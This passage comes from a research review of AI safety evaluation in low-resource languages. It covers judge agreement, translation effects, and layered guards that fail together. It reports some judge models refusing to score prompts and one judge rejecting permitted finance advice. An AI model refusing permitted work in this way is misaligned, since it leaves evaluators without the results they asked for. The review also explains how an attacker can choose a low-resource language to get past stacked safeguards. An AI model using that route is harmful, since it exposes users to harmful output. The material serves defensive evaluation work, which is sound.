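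Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of safety and ten of general ability. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus mainly on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to build tests for these languages, but they focus on them much less often when testing safety. The gap is probably wider for the most dangerous subjects, since the Frontier Model Forum says tests of advanced cyber, chemical and biological capabilities are especially concentrated in English.

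The review scores each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of its design. The 27 safety benchmarks did worst on dialects and code-switching, averaging 0.44. Eighteen scored zero, and only three got full marks. Two of these are for Singapore, where people mix languages in everyday speech, and the third is the jailbreak test by Yoo and colleagues. On locally derived harm categories, the safety benchmarks averaged 0.81.

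These scores are rough. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors gave the same score 51% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time. Agreement was particularly low on dialects and code-switching. They then tightened the definitions and updated the scores. A more generous reader might still raise some of the 18 zeros to one, but would be unlikely to find 18 benchmarks that treat mixed language systematically.

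Mustafa and Wu also criticise benchmarks for hiding differences between languages behind combined scores, but their own table gives this criticism little support. Benchmarks scored highest on reporting by language, averaging 1.44, and 19 of the 27 received full marks. All seven that scored zero test only one language, so they have no results to break down by language. A more convincing complaint in the review is that researchers often report results by language without analysing why they differ.

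A low score in a language can also reflect the quality of the test. In a shared task on hate speech in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English, the best system scored higher in Bodo (F1 of 0.85) than in English (0.81), though Bodo had the fewest resources. The organisers attribute this partly to better data. Human annotators agreed much more often on the Bodo examples than on the English ones, so there were fewer doubtful labels to count against a system.

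Only five of the safety benchmarks systematically measure how often a system rejects harmless text. Such rejections can be a large problem outside English. Yoo and colleagues tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones.

### How well judges agree with people

To check an LLM judge, researchers ask people to label a sample of the same answers. Simple percentages can mislead when nearly all answers are safe, so many studies report Cohen's κ instead:

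κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If both call 90% of answers safe, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they then agree on 90% of the answers, κ is only 0.44.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge 60,000 answers from ten models in 12 South Asian languages. The prompts concern local subjects such as caste and religion, but the researchers wrote them in English before native speakers translated them. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of the answers. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged a κ of about 0.64, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. The annotators agreed with one another at a κ of 0.67, so GPT-4o did almost as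 well as another person would have.

GPT-4o's remaining errors were mostly unsafe answers that it labelled safe. A closer study of 400 answers found 33 of these, along with 15 harmless answers labelled unsafe. GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of all 60,000 answers unsafe. If the sample is representative, the true share was about 23%, and GPT-4o missed roughly a third of the unsafe answers.

Judge errors also weaken the paper's main result, that only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in every language. Suppose a model's 12 answers to a prompt all deserve the same label, and the judge mislabels 12% of answers at random, which is about the error rate in that sample. All 12 labels would then match only about 22% of the time (0.88 to the power of 12). Real errors are probably less random, since a confusing prompt may mislead the judge in several languages. Still, much of the inconsistency could come from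 the judge, GPT-4o, rather than from the models. The judge's instructions also count factual errors as unsafe, so a model that knows less in Odia can look more dangerous in that language.

A fairer test of the judge keeps the answers the same and changes only their language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They machine-translated English questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, and gave every version to six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's α, which is similar to κ but allows more than two raters.

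For questions about violence, crime and similar harms, the judges' agreement on whether an answer was safe was 0.60 in English, 0.61 in French, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Percentage agreement hardly changed, from 92% in English to 90% in Telugu, so a study that reported only percentages would have missed the decline. However, each language had only 56 question-answer pairs, and there were no human labels to show which judges were right.

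Language was not the main problem in a second set of questions, about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. There α was close to zero in all six languages, including English. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while most of the other judges accepted nearly all of them. (The French and Farsi results for this set are identical to the last digit, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

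### Which languages get a human check

Several studies have found close agreement between judges and people. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) used GPT-4o to score harmfulness on a five-point scale. Its scores matched those of a native-speaking graduate student on 85% of English answers, 81% of Chinese and 78% of Hindi, with 400 answers in each language. The judges in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, agreed with people even more often, though on simpler labels, and the Zhou study covered mixes of English with Spanish or Chinese. This is good evidence that LLM judges can work outside English, but English, Chinese and Spanish are among the languages with the most digital text, and even Hindi has far more than Igbo or Lao.

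| Study | Languages outside English | Judge | Human check of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 12 South Asian | GPT-4o | All 12, κ from 0.57 to 0.69 |
| Nawal and colleagues | Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao, Haitian Creole | GPT-4o | Chinese and Hindi only |
| Vij and colleagues | Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | One unnamed model | All nine, disagreement from under 5% to 18.9% |
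| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi, Telugu | Six models | None |

Researchers often don't check LLM judges in the languages where the judges are most likely to fail. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers from computational linguistics that use LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages that most needed checking. One team built a judge for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Ten of the 33 papers used a GPT model as their only judge.

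Eight of the 33 papers in the review made no comparison with people or reference labels, and three of these eight judged answers in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Only four of the 33 papers deal with safety or toxicity, and three of those four are among the eight that made no such comparison. The review covers papers from one archive up to November 2025, found by searching titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some better examples.

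### Translating an answer before judging it

Evaluators who lack an Igbo speaker could translate the answers into English and judge the translation. Nawal and colleagues tried this on samples from a larger experiment, in which ten models decided whether to fetch a web page for a harmful request and then wrote an answer. GPT-4o judged each sampled answer twice, once in the original language and once in machine translation.

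| Answers | Harmful, judged in the original | Harmful, judged in English | Changed to harmful | Changed to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, request in Igbo | 46.6% | 57.1% | 31 | 14 |
| Igbo, request in English | 47.9% | 57.4% | 20 | 4 |
| Swahili, request in Swahili | 51.4% | 58.8% | 18 | 7 |
| Swahili, request in English | 49.7% | 49.1% | 8 | 9 |
| Lao, request in Lao | 49.3% | 58.7% | 10 | 3 |
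| Haitian Creole, request in Haitian Creole | 48.7% | 51.3% | 3 | 1 |

In both experiments, the share of Igbo answers judged harmful rose by about ten percentage points as a result of translation. These increases, and the one for Swahili requests, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The increase for Lao was almost as large, but with only 75 answers it could be chance.

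GPT-4o may have missed harm in Igbo that it detected in English, or the translation software may have turned vague or broken Igbo into clear English instructions, making an answer look more useful than it was. The study had no Igbo speakers to check which was true, and its other checks gave mixed evidence. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the original answers in all four low-resource languages and labelled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o had, which counts against the idea that GPT-4o missed a lot. When the team added a second translation system, the original answer and its two translations all got the same label for only 60% of answers to Igbo requests.

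Most of the labels that changed after translation were borderline cases. A score of 3 or more counted as harmful, and 3 means the model complied with the request without taking precautions. With a threshold of 4 or 5, the labels before and after translation agreed at least about 90% of the time. Translation therefore has more effect on whether a judge flags a half-helpful answer than on whether it flags a full set of harmful instructions.

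The study also measures how often models fetched the page, which software records without a judge. Models fetched it for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the six other languages. This difference shows that the change of language affected the models, whether or not it also affected the judge.

### Answers that are harmless by accident

Vij and colleagues give an example of incidental non-assistance, an answer that does no harm only because the model failed to understand or write the language. A prompt in Telugu asked whether a named man in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika. The model wrote several sentences of near-nonsense about a film star, then switched to English and described where an American actress was born. The answer revealed nothing private, so a test that counts only harmful answers would record a success, even though the model never refused.

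Enough answers like this can make a weak model look safe. In experiments by Nawal and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, agreed to fetch the page for 64.2% of harmful requests in English and 98.0% in Swahili. Yet only 10.8% of its scored answers in Swahili were harmful, compared with 40.0% in English. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the model was nearly four times safer in Swahili.

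To find out why, the team asked models to write an English summary of each harmful request. The four smallest models, with three to 14 billion parameters, identified the goal of 99.2% of the requests in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The harmful share of their answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across these four languages. Refusals stayed at about 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. If evaluators exclude the unusable answers, the harmful share is about 72% in English and 68% in the other languages, so most of the apparent improvement disappears.

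The four commercial models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, understood far more of the requests. After they fetched a page, their harmful share instead rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the same four languages. A small model that learns better Igbo could therefore become more dangerous in Igbo unless its refusals also improve.

An evaluator can label harmless answers as either refusals or failures. When the team required answers in Igbo, 8.9% of the small models' harmless answers were refusals, 19.3% blamed the language, and 69.6% were unusable. For the commercial models, 81.3% were refusals. Another language model assigned these labels, and no person checked them. The label for unusable answers also covers vague, general replies, some of which may have been deliberately unhelpful. Not counting these replies as failures lowers the combined share of unusable and language-blaming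 answers in Igbo and Swahili from 79.2% to 62.5%.

### Government tests and developers' reports

In the joint exercise that produced the Telugu example, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. People made the final decision on every label in the published safety results. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and results in each language were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The exception was privacy, where both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about eight and 14 points.

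The judge was not consistently more reliable in languages with more digital text. Its judgments differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was below 5% in Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili.

People found most answers acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with them on about 21% of answers, averaged across languages and models. The automated judge may have done little better than that in Japanese.

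Differences between the annotation teams could explain part of this pattern, because each institute labelled its own languages and most languages had few reviewers. The Cantonese figure also comes from an easier set of prompts, with no jailbreaks, the category that caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. Canada's evaluators still called the judge their most serious problem in Cantonese. The judge accepted answers that encouraged wrongdoing as long as they gave no detailed steps, and it failed to take the region into account.

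The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) covers an earlier exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. Automated scores were fairly similar across languages, with some outliers, but Singapore's AI Safety Institute reports that people who knew the languages helped find errors in the scores. Similar scores from an automated judge are therefore little reassurance if nobody has checked them.

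Developers have begun to publish some results by language. In 2026 Anthropic tested how Claude Mythos Preview handled harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found minimal differences. All seven languages have much more digital text than Igbo or Burmese. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic published its first comparison of a model's accuracy in English and in several low-resource languages. Such figures don't measure safety, but they would help readers judge whether a low rate of harmful answers in one of those languages arises because the model refuses or because it does not refuse but gives no useful help.

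The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking LLM judges separately in each language and reporting results by language, dialect or script, and type of harm, along with how often the raters disagreed. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Anthropic is well placed to do this because, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are forms of one model, and Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Sending both the same requests in Hausa would show how much protection those safeguards add in that language.

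## Several safeguards failing on the same request

A guard model that misses half of the harmful requests in Hausa is less dangerous if the main model refuses most of the requests that get through. The risk depends on how often every safeguard fails on the same request, which tests of individual safeguards do not measure. A shared weakness in one language can make these joint failures much more common, even when the safeguards have nothing else in common.

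### Why average miss rates mislead

A hypothetical system has three layers: an input guard, the main model's refusals and an output guard. In English, they miss 5%, 10% and 10% of harmful requests, respectively. In a low-resource language that accounts for 5% of all harmful requests, they miss 40%, 50% and 50%. We assume for now that the layers fail independently within each language.

If p_k(l) is the share of harmful requests that layer k misses in language l, the share that gets past all three is

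J(l) = p₁(l) × p₂(l) × p₃(l)

In English, 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.05%, of harmful requests get through. In the low-resource language, the figure is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 10%. English accounts for 95% of harmful requests and the low-resource language for 5%, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.55%.

A developer who knows only each layer's average miss rate (6.75%, 12% and 12%) would multiply the three and get 0.10%. The true rate is more than five times higher, and about nine in ten of the requests that get through are in the low-resource language.

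The averages don't show that all three layers are weak on the same small group of requests. The developer might not notice this from the correlation between the layers' misses either. Across all requests, that correlation is only about 0.07 for the model and the output guard, which looks negligible.

An attacker can choose the language, so the 5% share offers no protection. A harmful request has a 10% chance of getting through in the low-resource language and a 0.05% chance in English. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who sends ten different requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one through in the low-resource language, compared with 0.5% in English.

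The example also shows that improving the input guard helps more in the low-resource language than in English. Halving the guard's miss rate in the low-resource language lowers the overall figure from 0.55% to 0.30%, while halving it in English lowers the figure only to 0.52%.

Safeguards do not always weaken in the same languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that some models refuse more reliably in Bengali than in English, which would partly make up for a guard that is weaker in Bengali.

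### Links between failures within a language

Independence within a language is a generous assumption. An unfamiliar slang word or a harm that no training set describes could mislead all three layers at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate of two layers that check the same input:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If ρ is 0.4, two layers that each miss 50% jointly miss 35%, compared with 25% if their misses were independent. Two layers that each miss 10% jointly miss 4.6%, compared with 1%. The same correlation therefore raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor in English, where each layer is good and the joint rate under independence would be very low.

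In the worst case, the other layers miss everything that the best layer misses, so they add no protection. The invented system would then let through 5% of harmful requests in English, 40% in the low-resource language and 6.75% overall. Switching languages would make an attacker eight times as likely to succeed instead of 200 times, but only because protection in English would be much weaker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed say that researchers had not measured this kind of dependence for any pair of language-model safeguards. They measured it for seven safeguards, in English only and mainly with Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model. Their attacker knew which safeguard it faced and adapted its prompts. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model cut that to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference.

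The team then removed the guard model and attacked the other six safeguards as one system. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time. The rate predicted from separate tests was 47%, based on the harmful requests that had got past each of the six individually. Separate tests also underestimated the success rate for all four pairs of safeguards that the team attacked together.

Some harmful requests were much more likely than others to be answered, whichever safeguard was in place. This difference explained 71% of the correlation between the six weaker safeguards' failures. Language could have a similar effect by making a request harder for every safeguard to handle, though the study did not test that.

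Adding layers can also block harmless requests. The full set of seven left 83% of harmless test prompts unanswered, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests. These prompts were harmless counterparts of harmful ones, so the rate for everyday questions could be lower. Even so, a developer who adds several guards to make up for weak protection in Hausa should check how many harmless Hausa questions still get an answer.

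### Three safeguards in ten African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from one set of low-resource languages. The team tested guard models, models' own answers and refusal detectors (classifiers that label whether an answer is a refusal) in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Each language has about 2,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful, all based on situations in countries where people speak the language. xAI's Grok 3 wrote the prompts in English, Google's software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. The team ran both the English and the translated prompts, so only the language differed between them.

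The guard models did badly. In the African languages, nearly half had an F1 of 53.1% or less, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, while random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split set. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly erred by missing harm, while the other guards more often flagged harmless prompts. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose model with extra training on African languages, reached 90.6% on the same task, so the prompts were possible to classify.

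An LLM judge scored how well each of the models' own answers handled the risk and how well it was written. The table shows some of the scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
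| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost only two points on safety, so a weak guard model would matter much less in front of it than in front of Llama 3.1 8B. Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. The study reports no such check for the other seven languages.

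Llama's safety score of 32.2 does not mean that two-thirds of its answers were dangerous, because a model could also fail by refusing harmless prompts. The judge gave no credit for incidental non-assistance either (answers that are harmless only because the language is poor). Azime and colleagues found such answers often, and Llama's language quality score of 8.4 suggests that little of its output was usable. When they trained two small models on prompts paired with good answers, many accidental failures became proper refusals or redirections. The models' safety scores rose from 50.5 to 73.9 and from 50.3 to 68.7.

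The existing refusal detector that the team tested scored below 70 F1 in both English and the African languages. The team's own detector scored above 90 in both, but Grok 3 wrote the refusals used to train and test it, so the detector may do worse on other models' answers. The older detector also found few refusals in most of the African languages, while the new one found more. Missing refusals makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

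Some judge models refused to score some prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no verdict on 5% of harmful prompts in English and 36% in the African languages. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 63% and 71%, and the team replaced it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost no such failures. An evaluator who dropped the missing verdicts would lose mainly harmful cases and, with Gemini, far more of them in the African languages than in English.

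*AFRIGUARD* reports its guard and model tests separately, so the results don't show how often both safeguards fail on the same request. If a guard misses half of the harmful requests and a model answers half of them, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Azime and colleagues ran the same prompts through the guards and the models, so they could count the overlap from the results they already have.

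### Joint leaks from a retrieval system

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, counted the requests that two layers both missed. They tested a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and uses what it finds to write an answer. The collection held 100 invented English documents, each with one piece of personal information. They asked for each piece in English, Chinese, German, Arabic and Swahili, phrased three ways in each language, for a total of 1,500 requests.

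An input judge, Qwen2.5-7B with English instructions, decided whether to block each request. An output filter looked for patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers. The filter stopped every leak from the 60 documents that contained such data, in all five languages. The other 40 documents contained names and addresses, which the filter was not designed to catch. The table shows how many of those 40 leaked through at least one phrasing. The miss rates in the second column cover all requests.

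| Language | Requests the judge missed | Leaked with output filter only | Leaked with both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 35 | 0 |
| Chinese | 2.3% | 25 | 0 |
| German | 4.0% | 31 | 0 |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 30 | 3 |
| Swahili | 23.3% | 17 | 7 |

With only the output filter, English looked like the most dangerous language and Swahili the safest, but adding the judge reversed the order. Swahili had seemed safe partly because the system worked worse outside English, retrieving the right document and repeating the private detail less often. An evaluator who tested only the final answers, before adding the judge, would have put the extra protection in the wrong place.

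The judge let through at least one successful request for seven of the 17 documents that leaked in Swahili, or 41%. Li and colleagues point out that its overall block rate of about 77% therefore overstates how well it protected those documents. But the attacker had up to three chances at each document. If the judge misses 23.3% of requests at random, the chance that at least one gets through is 23% for a document with one successful phrasing, 41% for two and 55% for three. The judge's general weakness in Swahili could therefore produce the 41% figure, which is no evidence that the judge was especially bad at spotting the requests that leaked documents.

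The counts are small, so the 95% interval for the joint leak rate in Swahili runs from 7.5% to 30% and overlaps with the interval for Arabic. A single small model also translated, judged and answered the requests, and many of its translations of the most direct requests were only fragments. Mistral-7B, used as the judge with the same instructions, blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 requests, so a judge need not be weak in Swahili. However, none of the requests were harmless, so a judge that blocked everything would have done just as well.

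The filter's success with email addresses and numbers suggests one way to make a safeguard depend less on language, since those patterns look much the same in English and Swahili answers. In the invented three-layer system, an output guard that missed 10% in both languages would cut the share getting through in the low-resource language from 10% to 2%, with no change to the other two layers. Few kinds of harm have such a fixed form, though, and a filter that matches these patterns cannot recognize instructions for poisoning someone.

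### A filter in front of a model

Another study, *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026), lets readers count how often an input filter and a model's own refusals fail together. The filter compares each request with a fixed list of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts. A multilingual embedding model turns the request and each prompt into lists of 1,024 numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. The filter blocks the request if its numbers are close enough to those of any prompt on the list. It needs no translation and no training in the request's language.

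The team placed the filter in front of three models and tested it in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. It reduced successful attacks by an average of 96.2% and 50.0% on two benchmarks that consist mainly of familiar jailbreak patterns. The prompts on the filter's list come from the same collection as the first of these benchmarks. The average reductions were 43.7% and 18.6% on JailbreakBench and a content-safety dataset from Nvidia, which contain more varied requests. A list of known English attacks evidently helps much less with requests that do not resemble them.

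The 96.2% is misleading for another reason. The published success rates imply that the filter blocked 97% to 99% of the translated harmful prompts on that benchmark. But in the same study, it caught only 20% to 26% of harmful prompts when limited to blocking about 1% of harmless ones. The end-to-end test must have used a setting that allowed the filter to block many more harmless prompts. At one such setting, it blocked 44% of harmless Russian prompts and 80% of harmless English ones.

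The second benchmark is more useful for studying joint failures because the filter works on it with few false alarms. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, one can work out how many of the 500 harmful prompts in each language the filter missed. M2M100, an open translation model, translated the prompts from English. The table compares the number of joint failures with the number expected if the filter and the model failed independently.

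| Language | Missed by filter | Answered harmfully without filter | Both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 38 | 5 | 2 |
| Russian | 142 | 94 | 44 | 27 |
| Chinese | 137 | 73 | 29 | 20 |
| Arabic | 137 | 70 | 30 | 19 |

As in the invented example, both layers did worse in the other three languages than in English. Averaged over the four languages, the filter missed 22% of the prompts and the model answered 14% harmfully. If these failures were independent, both layers would fail on 3.0% of prompts. Calculating this separately for each language raises the prediction to 3.4%, but the actual rate was 5.4%. On this benchmark, the link between the two layers' failures within each language therefore raised the joint failure rate more than the differences between languages did.

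On the Nvidia benchmark, the same calculation for the same model predicts 13.1% and the actual figure is 13.8%, so the failures were almost independent within each language. The strength of the link between two layers' failures evidently depends on the requests. Russian, Chinese and Arabic also all have plenty of digital text, and differences between languages could matter more in a test that included a language with little of it, such as Twi.

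These results need some caution. The study gives identical counts for different models in several places, including the same Arabic results for Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5 on three benchmarks. The duplicates are probably copying errors. The Qwen results used here do not have that problem, but nobody has replicated them.

*MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) tested a detector with seven models, in English and Bangla, against harmful instructions hidden in documents such as emails and web pages. When the detector finds such an instruction, the system adds a warning to the model's own instructions. This lowered the average attack success rate from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. The detector therefore stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in English and a little over a fifth in Bangla, though the final rates were almost equal.

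The averages do not show how uneven one model became across languages. The detector cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-9B from 41% to 11% in English, but only from 45% to 33% in Bangla. A safeguard that works better in English can create a language gap in a system that hardly had one.

### Defences that share the model's weakness

A simple way to add a safeguard is to ask the model to check its own answer. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested this on six models in ten languages, including Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* The rate of unsafe answers before the check correlated strongly with the rate after it (0.88). They conclude that less safe languages stay less safe, even though the check tends to help them more in absolute terms. The correlation seems to pool different models and attacks as well as languages,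 so it does not isolate the effect of language.

Self-checking cut Llama 3.1 70B's rate of unsafe answers to ordinary harmful requests from 13.5% to 6.5% in English. In Telugu, the rate started at 49.5% and was still 34.5% after the check. A model that failed to recognize harm in a Telugu request will probably have trouble recognizing it in its own Telugu answer. Self-checking also requires some general ability. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the rate of unsafe answers in English from 11.5% to 27.5%.

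The team's alternative was a small separate classifier that reads the answers. Its best versions reached an F1 of 0.87 to 0.89 on answers to two kinds of jailbreak, but only 0.68 on other models' answers to ordinary harmful requests. Its best and worst languages varied by version. On one kind of jailbreak, it did better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili than in other languages. A separate classifier can evidently be strong where the main model is weak, which makes it useful as a second layer. Part of the advantage may be artificial, because the classifier also had to flag unusable answers, and these may be easy to spot in languages that the model writes badly.

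In the same study, the language that produced more unsafe answers varied with the attack. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 11.5% of ordinary harmful requests in English and 47.5% in Telugu. With a jailbreak that rewrites requests in formal logic, the rates were 80.0% in English and 19.0% in Telugu, perhaps because the jailbreak works only if the model can interpret the rewritten request. A different jailbreak against Claude Sonnet 4 never succeeded in English but succeeded 47.5% of the time in Swahili. To find the worst case, developers have to test combinations of attack and language.

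No study found for this subject counts how many harmful requests in a low-resource language get past all three of an input guard, the model's refusals and an output guard. Li and colleagues come closest for a low-resource language, with two layers and a few dozen documents. The claim that a full set of safeguards fails together in Hausa or Igbo is therefore an inference from separate tests. The inference is reasonable because *AFRIGUARD* found both guards and answers to be worse in the same ten languages, but nobody knows how often they all fail on the same request.

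### Translating every request into English

If safeguards work best in English, an obvious remedy is to translate every request into English and check the translation. The developer would then need only one good guard model and could add a language without collecting safety data in it.

Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, give the best evidence that translating text into English before classifying it can work. They tested this on toxic comments in 17 languages, using data that people had written and labelled. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best available original-language classifier in 13 of 16 languages, when neither classifier had trained on the same kind of data as the test set. Choosing the best combination for each language favours translation because there were more combinations to choose from, but translation still won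 in 12 of 16 languages when the team used one fixed classifier.

Translation outperformed classifiers trained on the same kind of comments in the same language in only three of seven languages. Translation therefore looks more useful as a substitute for missing data than as a replacement for a good local classifier.

The gain from translation over a multilingual classifier was larger in languages with more digital text and better machine translation, so translation helps least in the languages where developers most need it. Bell and colleagues warn that it could widen the gap between languages. But when Llama 3.1 8B acted as the classifier, it judged comments more accurately after translating them into English in six of the seven lower-resource languages, though a conventional English classifier was even more accurate in most of those languages. A small model may process Amharic so badly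 that even a poor translation improves its accuracy.

Toxic comments are also an easier test than many harmful requests. An insult is often still recognizable after a rough translation, while a request for help with fraud may depend on one local term. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that translation can hide toxic content or introduce it, and that errors are a particular problem in dialects and mixed-language text. Without speakers of the language, it is hard to tell which of these has happened, as Nawal and colleagues found with Igbo.

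The retrieval audit tested translating requests into English before judging them, and the input judge then blocked fewer requests in the two languages with joint leaks. Its block rate fell from 76.7% to 71.3% for Swahili and from 96.3% to 90.0% for Arabic. The rates for Chinese and German changed by about one point in either direction. But the Swahili requests were themselves machine translations from English, and the same small model translated them back, so it could not recover any harmful intent lost in the first translation. The result is a reason to be wary of weak translators, but it doesn't show how well a good one would work on requests written by Swahili speakers.

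Bell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate toxic comments because its safety training treated them as harmful. A refusal contains nothing toxic, so an English classifier that receives it instead of the translated comment may let the comment through. Extra training on translation lowered the refusal rate in every language, and in a sample checked by people, the retrained model translated everything the original had refused. The extra training also improved toxicity detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with more digital text. A system could also treat a refusal as a reason to block or review the message.

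A translator can improve every guard and still leave the whole system no safer. Suppose both guards in the invented three-layer system now read English translations, while the main model still reads and answers the original. The translator loses the harmful meaning 20% of the time, and the guards otherwise perform as they do in English. The input guard's miss rate in the low-resource language falls from 40% to 24%, and the output guard's from 50% to 28%. The model still answers half of the harmful requests. Multiplying the three rates suggests that only 3.4% of harmful requests now get through, down from 10%.

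That calculation assumes the translator's mistakes on the request and on the answer are unrelated. If the same slang term appears in both and the translator gets it wrong both times, the two guards fail together. In the worst case, where every mistake affects both texts, the guards jointly miss 20% plus 0.5% of the remaining 80%, which is 20.4%. Half of those requests also get past the model, so 10.2% get through. That is slightly more than before the developer added the translator, even though tests of each guard alone would show a large improvement.

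The English classifier becomes a shared point of failure too. If the developer uses it for both checks in every language, a harm it does not recognize in English also gets past both checks in Swahili, Thai and Polish. Taiwan's cash-machine scam, for example, is missing from its training data, and even a perfect translation would not change that.

A developer could check both the original request and its translation, and block the request if either looks harmful. This could catch harmful content that the translator loses, but it would also block every harmless request that either check wrongly flags. Whether the benefit outweighs the extra false alarms depends on how often both checks miss the same harmful requests, which a developer can find out only by running both on the same prompts from native speakers.

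## Translating English safety data and its labels

Developers can also translate the English training data into other languages once, in advance, and train a guard model on the result. The translated examples need labels, and paying people to judge each one in each language is expensive. Many teams therefore use label projection, which gives each translated example the label of its English original without anyone judging it again.

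Guards trained on translated English safety data catch far more harm in languages like Arabic, Thai and Hindi than guards trained only on English. But translation also copies wrong English labels into every other language, and the usual quality checks do not find them.

Label projection was still in use in 2026. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes copying English labels into its other languages instead of relabeling the examples in each. Its developers translate only their basic harmful prompts and the harmless counterparts, because they trust those labels most. They leave out the jailbreak versions, whose wording is specific to English and whose labels are less reliable. *YuFeng-XGuard* instead describes having a model relabel the examples after translation.

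### From English examples to a 17-language guard

PolyGuard, the guard model that Kumar and colleagues trained on translations of WildGuardMix, is a good example because they document each step.

Models produced many of the English labels. Even for 9,491 prompts that people had written, the WildGuard team used GPT-4 to decide which were harmful. Kumar and colleagues then used Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o to sort the English examples into categories of harm, and settled disagreements using the existing labels and a much larger Llama model. The larger model tended to flag more harm, so the final data contains more harm labels than either of the first two models assigned.

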